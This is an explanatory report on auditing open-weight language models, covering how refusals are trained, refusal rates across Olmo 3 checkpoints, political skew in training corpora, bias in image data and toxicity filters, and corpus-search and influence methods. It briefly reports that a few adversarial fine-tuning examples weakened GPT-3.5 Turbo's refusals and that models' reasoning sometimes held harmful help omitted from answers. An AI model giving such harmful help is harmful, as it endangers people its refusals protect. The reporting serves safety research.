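# Using open-weight models to audit training data and test the robustness of safety refusals

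## What a model release contains and what outsiders can test with it

A language model is a program that produces text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and others have published the weights of many of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let people use those models through a website or a programming interface.

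Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine the model itself as well as its answers. Researchers use that access to work out what text the model learned from and whether that text explains its biases. They also test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after its internals are altered. Both kinds of audit are limited by what the developer released, which varies considerably.

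### How a language model learns to refuse

Training starts with pre-training on a corpus, a very large body of text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the weights until the model predicts each token well from the ones before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained the version with 7 billion weights on about 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text and academic papers, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been tuned to behave as an assistant.

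Post-training does that tuning, and its usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with the replies they want and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. For a prompt x and a reply of n tokens y₁ … yₙ, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to each token of the reply, given the prompt and the reply so far. Nothing in the formula concerns safety. Refusal comes in through the data: as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, developers mix ordinary pairs with harmful prompts whose target reply is a refusal. The mixture needs surprisingly few of these. The same paper cites a 2023 finding that refusal pairs making up about 5% of the data often suffice for safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts. The Olmo 3 data fits that picture,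 since three safety collections supply 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts used to fine-tune the 7B reasoning model, or 4%.

Preference optimisation usually follows. In its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers supply two replies to a prompt and mark the better one, which can be a refusal. Training then makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Ettinger and colleagues add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

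Base models refuse some harmful requests even without post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for models after chat tuning, while both kinds refused 3% of harmless ones. One possible explanation is that text from ChatGPT, including refusals, had spread across the web and into newer corpora. The post's author could not determine whether this was true for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, two of the models involved, and acknowledged in a comment that their pre-training was not very transparent. Pythia 12B, an older model with a public corpus, refused 13% of harmful requests, though much of its output was nonsense. Another possible explanation is that some base models are deliberately trained on assistant-style text. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the later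 part of pre-training, which outsiders know only because the developers published the data.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A running list of numbers for each token connects the layers, and every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "residual stream" for this list.

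In a toy model, the stream holds three numbers per token. The token "cat" enters as (2, 0, 1), a list that the model looks up among its weights. Layer 1 has one weight, 1.5. It multiplies the first number by 1.5 and adds the result to the second, so the stream becomes (2, 3, 1). Layer 2 also has one weight, −1. It multiplies the first number by −1 and adds the result back to the first, which leaves (0, 3, 1). A final step converts that list into probabilities for the next token. The weights stay the same for every input once training has ended. The lists are activations, which the model computes for each input. A token that entered as (0, 4, 1) would pass through both layers unchanged because its first number is 0.

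A real layer also moves information between tokens in an attention step and applies a non-linear function in a second step. It still adds its results to the stream, and as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer writes there stays unless a later layer removes it, as layer 2 does above. The lists are also much longer in real models. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and a stream of 512 numbers per token. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model from 2025, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, so recording the stream after every layer for a ten-token prompt produces about 6.5 million stream activations.

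Anyone who has the weights can record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can then compare activations across prompts, or change some of them during the computation and see how the output changes. Researchers use such comparisons to find the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused requests differ on average from those for answered ones.

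### Three levels of access

By sending prompts and reading replies, an auditor with access only to a model's interface can measure how often the model refuses a fixed list of requests, whether its political answers lean one way, and how much either result changes with the wording. But the model behind the interface may change. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a team that tested GPT-4's mathematics through OpenAI's website without knowing which version was answering or how much randomness the site applied.

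Some companies also sell limited fine-tuning through the interface. In June 2025, OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data, down from a gigabyte when the CSET researchers began. It returned three measures of training progress and nothing from inside the model. Outsiders can still use such a service to test robustness. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, in which a handful of adversarial training examples weakened its refusals. The experimenters could detect this effect but could not see what had changed inside the model.

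Once auditors download a model's weights, no company can update or withdraw their copy. Having the weights also makes it possible to test which internal components a refusal depends on, whether refusals survive further training, and how changing a single setting affects the model's answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the last kind on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, which have a switch that makes them write out their reasoning before they answer. With the same weights, turning the switch on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, though the difference in the largest could be due to chance. The researchers could also read the reasoning, which companies usually hide in closed models and which sometimes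 contains harmful help that the model leaves out of its final answer.

Published weights are files of numbers that do not list the sources in the training corpus. They are also too small to hold a full copy of the text. Olmo 3 7B, for example, saw more than 800 training tokens for every weight it has. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of open-weight models often reveal very little about their data beyond the token count. Researchers can sometimes infer undisclosed data from a model's behaviour. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) mention in a footnote to *Pythia* that they found out what a commercial model, Jurassic-1, had trained on by extracting passages through its interface, and then confirmed it privately with the developers. But this kind of inference gives evidence about particular texts, and an auditor who wants to know, say, what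 share of a corpus discusses abortion needs the corpus itself.

Fully open models come with their training data, training code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, was an early suite built to provide all of these. It has 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, all trained on public data, and a tool that reconstructs exactly which text each model saw at each step. Outsiders need both the checkpoints and the corpus to test when the frequency of a term in the corpus starts to affect a model's accuracy on questions involving that term. Biderman and colleagues ran this test on Pythia and found that in models of 2.8 billion weights and up, the link appeared only after about 45% of training.

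The two newer releases extend this to much larger training runs. Apertus, from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, comes with checkpoints and with scripts that rebuild its 15-trillion-token corpus. Its developers say they left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and that verbatim recall stayed low even for passages repeated 128 times in training. Outsiders can check both claims because they can see what the model was trained on. Olmo 3 adds the post-training data and a checkpoint for every stage, so an auditor can look for the stage at which the model began to refuse.

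Latif and colleagues tested each checkpoint of the 7B versions on two public collections of harmful requests. They collected one reply per request and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the replies. "Instruct" models answer directly, while "Think" models write out their reasoning first.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
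| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe responses, and later stages reversed some of it. The Instruct model's unsafe rate rose by less than one point on SORRY-Bench, which deserves little weight, but it doubled on AILuminate. Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Ettinger and colleagues had reported a safety score for the 7B Think model that improved at every stage, from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7. The two teams used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Others can check whether it does because the checkpoints are public.

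Checkpoints show when a behaviour changed, but not why. The Instruct and Think branches differ in both data and training objectives, so Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap between them to reasoning training. To identify causes, an auditor has to control the data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports an experiment in which copies of a model received different text in the last stretch of pre-training, then identical fine-tuning and DPO. The copies looked alike after fine-tuning, but after DPO they refused at different rates. Because post-training was the same, the difference must come from the earlier text, although the experiment did not identify a mechanism.

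Full retraining is expensive and slow, so experimenters tend to repeat only the end of a training run. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 Think 32B cost about $2.75 million and took 56 days to train on 1,024 processors. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues retrained Pythia models over the last 7% and 21% of training, using text with mostly feminine pronouns, and this lowered a measure of gender bias.

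Even a fully open release has gaps that matter to an auditor. The corpus behind the standard Pythia models holds 334 billion tokens, but training stopped at 300 billion, so a passage in the published corpus may not have been used in training. Olmo 3's developers published the replies that taught the Think model how to handle harmful requests, but they generated those replies with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. An auditor can read every refusal in the set and still not know what data shaped DeepSeek R1.

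### What researchers have done with published weights

The CSET study is the most direct evidence on how much of this access researchers use. Miller and colleagues chose eight open-weight families: GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen, Qwen-1.5 and Phi-3. They selected for popularity and performance, measured by downloads and leaderboard appearances on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but made exceptions for the two Qwen families to include more Chinese models. For each family they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, 557 in all. They discarded papers that only mentioned or prompted the model, and searched the rest for passages showing exactly what the researchers had done.

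That left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. About 67% fine-tuned a model. About 27%, roughly 70 papers, examined model internals such as activations or individual weights, and the same share compressed models to make them cheaper to run. The 27% figure would be lower among all papers that use open-weight models, because the researchers had already excluded those that only sent prompts.

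For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. A targeted search found eight more papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-3 models through the company's interface. This result is partly expected, since the companies allow little besides prompting. But it suggests that their limited fine-tuning services had not become a working substitute for weights, at least in the years covered.

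The sample has several biases, most of which Miller and colleagues list. It omits papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract, as well as unpublished work by companies and governments. Citations are a rough proxy for importance. American models are over-represented, and every model family in the sample dates from April 2024 or earlier, so the study describes research habits from before the current generation of open-weight models.

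For audits of training data, the choice of model families matters more than any of these. None of the eight families came with open pre-training data. The researchers selected for popularity and benchmark scores, which left out models that people choose because the corpus and checkpoints are available. They note that their results also omit the research uses those models enable.

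## Measuring political and social content in a published corpus

A model's training corpus is too large for an auditor to read in full. Dolma 3, the main pre-training corpus of Olmo 3, takes up about four terabytes. Auditors therefore draw a random sample, use a classifier to label each document in it, compare some of those labels with human judgements, and estimate how common each label is in the corpus.

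In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took these steps with the training data of Olmo 3 7B, Pythia 12B and Falcon2 11B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The three pre-training corpora share no named dataset, but all draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so some pages probably appear in more than one corpus. Other researchers had repeatedly found that language models give left-leaning answers. Many assumed that training data was the cause, but few had checked how much left-leaning and right-leaning text it held. The team has revised the study since 2025 to cover newer models.

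### Drawing and labelling the sample

The team used reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample in a single pass through the corpus. The program keeps the first N documents, then adds each later document i with probability N/i, replacing one of the N at random. With N = 2, the third document is added with probability 2/3, and each of the first two remains with probability 1 − (2/3 × 1/2), which is also 2/3.

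The team sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other corpora, except Olmo 3's DPO data, which has only about 255,000 documents, so they processed all of it. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as documents that were not in English. Sampling error is small, about 0.05 percentage points either way for a category that makes up 4% of Dolma 3, so most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

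Two open-weight language models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The criteria in the prompt were partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions a document supports, and whether it covers only one side. A document counted as left-leaning or right-leaning if one model gave it that label and the other labelled it neutral. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's took precedence. "Neutral" covers centrist writing as well as recipes and product pages.

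Ceron and colleagues tested this pair of models on two sets of human-labelled documents. Recall is the share of documents in a category that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its hits that are correct.

| Test set | Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,923 US news articles | Left | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| | Neutral | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| | Right | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 145 web documents from Dolma | Left | 0.97 | 0.81 |
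| | Right | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The results for web documents look better, but that test was easier because it included only documents whose positions all fell on the same side, and no neutral ones. The precision of 0.97 therefore does not measure how often the classifier mistakes a neutral web page for a left-leaning one. The news test did include neutral articles, and the classifier gave 14% of them a partisan label. That rate cannot hold for the corpus, because the classifier flagged only 6% of Dolma 3. A recipe is presumably easier to recognise as neutral than a report about Congress. But neither test measures the error rate on ordinary neutral pages, which make up about 94% of the sample.

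### How small error rates distort rare categories

That missing number matters. Suppose a sample holds 100,000 documents, of which 4,000 are left-leaning, 2,000 right-leaning and 94,000 neutral. A classifier with a recall of 0.81 finds 3,240 of the left-leaning documents. If it also mislabels 1% of the neutral ones as left-leaning, that adds 940 false positives. It then labels 4,180 documents as left-leaning, 22% of them incorrectly. The estimated share of 4.2% is close to the true 4% only because the 760 documents it missed nearly offset the 940 false positives.

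An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here p̂ is the share of documents the classifier flagged, and q₁ is the classifier's recall. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of documents outside the category that it does not flag. In the example, 940 false hits among 96,000 documents that are not left-leaning give a specificity of 0.9902. The formula then gives 0.0320 / 0.8002, or 4%.

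In practice, auditors also have to estimate the error rates. An auditor who checks 200 neutral documents should expect two mistakes if the true rate is 1% and four if it is 2%, a difference that chance can easily hide. Assuming 2% instead of 1% would lower the corrected share from 4% to 2.8%. Weak classifiers make this worse because the denominator approaches zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction then becomes unstable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends drawing the validation documents with the same sampling design as the audit, because error rates from a convenient test set may not apply to the audited documents.

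Rarer categories are even harder to measure. If there were 400 left-leaning documents instead of 4,000, about three quarters of the hits would be wrong. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, notes that when only about one record in a thousand is a true case, a classifier needs near-perfect specificity to avoid producing more false hits than true ones.

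### Left-leaning and right-leaning shares in six datasets

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six datasets. The last two rows are the data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3.

| Dataset | Training stage | Left | Right | Left/right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
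| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pythia pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| SFT data | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 (5.75–6.90) |
| DPO data | Olmo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 (4.17–4.80) |

The intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling the documents 10,000 times, which assumes that every label is correct. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study of city council meetings, warns that intervals can be too narrow for this reason even when the classifier is 90% accurate.

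Classifier error probably doesn't explain the direction of the skew. In both tests the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, and dividing each share by its recall on web documents would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 1.95. False hits could explain the skew only if the classifier mislabeled about 1.8% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning and almost none as right-leaning. On the news test its false hits were fairly even, with roughly 140 on the left and 120 on the right.

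Its size is much less certain, especially in the fine-tuning data, where the right-leaning category has only 523 documents. If the classifier mislabelled one neutral document in a thousand as left-leaning and another as right-leaning, removing those errors would raise the ratio from 6.3 to 8.2.

The team also checked where documents came from. They labelled 94 American news outlets by the slant of their articles and counted documents from each side. Left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the matched documents in RefinedWeb, 85% in Dolma 3 and 80% in Dolmino 3. Ceron and colleagues describe this check as free of the classifier, but they counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right. The outlet list was also uneven, with 74 of the 94 leaning left. A corpus with the same number of articles from every outlet would therefore get 79% of them from left-leaning outlets,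 so the check adds little evidence.

An appendix gives results for Olmo 2, the previous generation. Its pre-training corpus had a ratio of 2.8 and its fine-tuning data a ratio of 11.8, both well above the Olmo 3 figures. If the labelling was comparable, developers' choices about data can considerably change the size of the skew without changing its direction.

What counts as left or right also depends on the scale. The prompt defines the two sides by the American parties. The separate list of policy issues treats support for international trade and alliances as left-leaning and support for free markets as right-leaning, so an essay in favour of free trade could be classed as either. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a single axis simplifies political opinion, and they do not argue that a corpus should be balanced. The ratio of 1.77 also does not measure how extreme or accurate the documents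 are.

### Comparing stances in the data with stances in the models

The second half of the study compares the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues: environmental protection, social welfare, civil rights and equality, international cooperation, free markets, law and order, spending cuts, and limits on migration.

To measure a model's stance, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They wrote six versions of each statement, combined each version with 12 sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to every combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The average answer ranges from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

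GPT-5.4 mini labeled whether documents supported or opposed each policy. A dataset's stance is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 622 / 1,056, or 0.59. On 200 documents with human labels, GPT-5.4 mini had an average precision of 0.78 and an average recall of 0.84. The two human annotators' agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.48 on spending cuts to 0.89 on the environment.

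Each dataset and each model then has eight numbers, one per issue. The correlation between a model's numbers and its data's numbers averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. For the Olmo 3 base model, it was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.96 with the fine-tuning data. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

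Five of the seven pairings involve Olmo 3, so the average mostly reflects one family. Giving each family equal weight lowers the average to 0.82. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only eight issues, and even Falcon2's interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

A more serious problem is that the four pre-training corpora express nearly the same positions. The correlations between them average 0.96, and the correlation between RefinedWeb and The Pile is 0.997. Falcon2's answers would therefore match The Pile, which its developers did not use, about as well as they match RefinedWeb. The study shows that models and web text lean the same way on the same issues, but not that a model took its views from its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations are not causal. Researchers can test for a causal link by changing the data and retraining the model.

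The classifiers are themselves language models, so both sides of the comparison may share a bias. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that naming a party changed how language models labelled political statements, even for centre-left and centre-right parties. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports that models gave more positive sentiment labels to politicians from left-libertarian parties than to those from right-authoritarian ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), researchers repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science and reached wrong conclusions on about 31% of hypotheses with the best models they tested. All three studies used older models than the political audit did. The third also found that the risk of a wrong conclusion falls as the measured effect grows, so the large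 left-right gaps are less likely to be wrong than the small differences between datasets.

Post-training changed the strength of the stances more than their direction. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later checkpoints. The fine-tuning data contained significantly stronger stances than the pre-training corpora on five of the eight issues, as did the DPO data on three. Some of the political content in the fine-tuning data may come from safety examples. The top words of one frequent topic include "request", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", which suggests an assistant declining to endorse a stereotype. However, the topic analysis may be unreliable, because it lists the same twenty topics for the DPO data, which consists of assistant replies, as for RefinedWeb, a web crawl.

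### Gender and ethnicity in an image corpus

Eight policy issues are very few data points for a correlation, whereas an audit of images provides thousands of comparisons. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in LAION-400M, a public set of images and captions from the web. They processed all 376 million pairs they could still download in September 2022.

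One program drew boxes around people, and three vision-language models labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of the people in a subset of the boxes. The team mostly kept cases on which all three models agreed, trained smaller classifiers on those cases, and ran the classifiers on the remaining 200 million boxes that were large enough to judge. The gender classifier was 97% accurate on held-out consensus labels, and 95% and 90% accurate on two datasets from other researchers.

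Ethnicity was harder to label. Two people labelled 648 images, and their agreement with the classifier (kappa 0.638) was almost as high as their agreement with each other (0.654). This may reflect how subjective the categories are more than how accurate the classifier is. Girrbach and colleagues state that the labels describe appearance, not identity.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group. More than half show no clear sign of ethnicity. The team searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with those captions 57% more often than their overall share would predict, Black people 51% more and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often.

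To see whether such patterns carry over to models, Girrbach and colleagues used thousands of words for social roles, such as "sailor". For each word, they took images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and computed the share that showed women. They compared these shares with the outputs of two kinds of model. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so they measured whether it placed each word closer to pictures of women or of men. Stable Diffusion generates images from text, so they generated 100 pictures per word and counted the women.

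A linear fit predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across 2,261 words, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, it predicted about 64%. Curved fits added only one to three percentage points. The remaining variation may come from indirect associations between words, training itself, or measurement noise.

This is stronger evidence of a link than the political study offers, because there are far more data points and they vary widely between roles, but it is still a correlation. Another web-scale image set would probably contain many of the same stereotypes, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, rather than on LAION-400M. The comparison was inconclusive for ethnicity because too few captions paired the role words with people who were not white.

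### What filters remove before training

A published corpus is what remains after its developers filter it. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts the usual toxicity filters into three kinds: lists of banned websites, lists of banned words, and classifiers that score text. Developers can also filter out dangerous knowledge as a safeguard, but the filters in these audits target offensive or low-quality writing.

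*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early audit. It examines C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from an April 2019 web crawl. C4's word filter discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, so the team rebuilt the corpus without the filter to see what was missing. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, and 21% of the text. Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms checked, words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

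Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The filter removed 42% of pages that their model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of White-aligned pages. The rare-category problem is severe here. African American English made up just 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the dialect model was trained on tweets, so many pages in that group may be mislabelled. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found a similar pattern in a newer corpus, RedPajama-v2, where 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

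Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier from an earlier version of Dolma removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. These losses are small, and part of the gap between women and men reflects what women are named for on the web, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women.

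Quality filters removed far more. One that favoured text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It still kept 69% of the sentences that the toxicity filters had flagged, so developers can't rely on quality filtering to remove most toxic text.

Such tools are still in use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applied Dolma's toxicity classifiers, which were trained on a public collection of rated comments, to a corpus of openly licensed text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited one of those classifiers and three other filters, including C4's word list. It also tested three guardrails, separate models that screen a deployed system's prompts and replies: Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

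C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, while Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Three of the four filters and all three guardrails also flagged particular groups at different rates, with no single pattern. A list of slurs, for example, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones because it contains few words about transgender people. The comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so these percentages are not removal rates for ordinary web text. C4's word list also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, but this figure is even less reliable, because a region needed only 50 sentences to enter the analysis and a few similar pages could produce it.

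The systems also disagreed about what is harmful. The kappa between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappas with them were only 0.34 and 0.30. On sentences that no filter had flagged, about two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which the filters do not cover.

Finally, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as evidence that the systems remove far too much. But they had picked more sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful cases, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46). Properly estimating how much harmless text a filter removes would require a random sample of everything it removed. Few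 outsiders can draw one, because most developers now release neither their filtering code nor its results, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports. C4 is an exception, since both its filtered and unfiltered versions are public.

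## Testing whether training data caused a model's bias

If training data caused models' political stances, we would expect the models' stances to correlate with those in the data, and they do, at 0.88. But a causal claim also implies that the same model would have answered differently if it had been trained on different text.

The direct test is to change the training text and retrain the model, which is expensive. Researchers therefore also use cheaper methods that give weaker evidence. They search the corpus for passages the model has repeated, or they estimate mathematically how much a single document affected an answer.

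### Searching the corpus for matching text

Reading trillions of tokens in order to find one phrase would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that avoids this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For a corpus that consists only of "the nurse said the doctor left", it looks like this:

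| Rank | Starting word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | doctor left |
| 2 | 6 | left |
| 3 | 2 | nurse said the doctor left |
| 4 | 3 | said the doctor left |
| 5 | 4 | the doctor left |
| 6 | 1 | the nurse said the doctor left |

The list is sorted, so suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it. "The" fills ranks 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so about 40 halvings are enough for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram counts a phrase in a corpus of that size in under 20 milliseconds on average, using an index of about 10 terabytes.

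OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same index to compare a model's reply with its training data. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool finds the longest matches. Suppose the model replies "the doctor said the nurse left". That reply falls between ranks 5 and 6 in alphabetical order, so the longest match starting at its first word must be with one of those two suffixes. The reply shares two words with rank 5 and one with rank 6, so that match is "the doctor". The program repeats this from every word of the reply and discards any match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves "the doctor", "said the", "the nurse" and "left".

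Those four matches cover the whole reply, yet the reply reverses who spoke and who left.

The real tool reduces this problem by keeping only matches that are long or contain rare words, about 23 for an average-length reply. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds per reply. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found that wording in the corpus. In another, the tool traced a step in a competition mathematics problem to the post-training data.

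An auditor can use this to see quickly whether a stereotyped phrase occurs in the corpus and who published it. But a match is weak evidence that a document produced the output, since ordinary English is full of repeated strings. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written documents with a training corpus from which they had removed overlapping documents. For at least half of the tokens in the human-written documents, the six preceding tokens also appeared together in the corpus, even though the writers had not copied from it.

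Long, unusual matches are stronger evidence that a document influenced the output, but many other documents may state the same fact in different words. Deleting one page about the Space Needle from the training data would probably leave the model's answer unchanged. The search can also miss the cause. A model that continues "the nurse said" with "she" may have learned this from a million sentences, none of which matches its output. Liu and colleagues chose verbatim matching because they assumed that documents that overlap with the output are likely to have influenced it, but they warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as support for it.

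### Estimating the influence of a document

An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the formula for the influence of a training document z on a test sentence s:

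$$\mathcal{I}(s, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(s, \theta^*)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)$$

θ* stands for the trained weights, and L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how the gradient, averaged over the training data, changes as the weights change. The last two terms and the minus sign give how the weights would shift if training put more emphasis on z. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the loss on s. A negative result means that more emphasis on z would make s more probable.

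Suppose a model has one weight, and the loss on a text is half the squared distance between that weight and the text's target value. Three training documents have targets of 1, 2 and 6, so training sets the weight to their average, 3, and H is 1. A test sentence has a target of 5. Its gradient is 3 − 5 = −2 and the third document's is 3 − 6 = −3, which gives an influence of −6. Removing the third document changes its emphasis by −1/3, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by 2. But retraining on the other two documents moves the weight to 1.5, and the test loss rises by about 4.1.

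The formula gets the direction of the effect right but underestimates its size, because it describes small changes and this test removed a third of the data. A bias auditor usually cares about a whole group of documents, such as all those that stereotype nurses, and removing that group is not a small change in the way that removing one document from a corpus of billions is.

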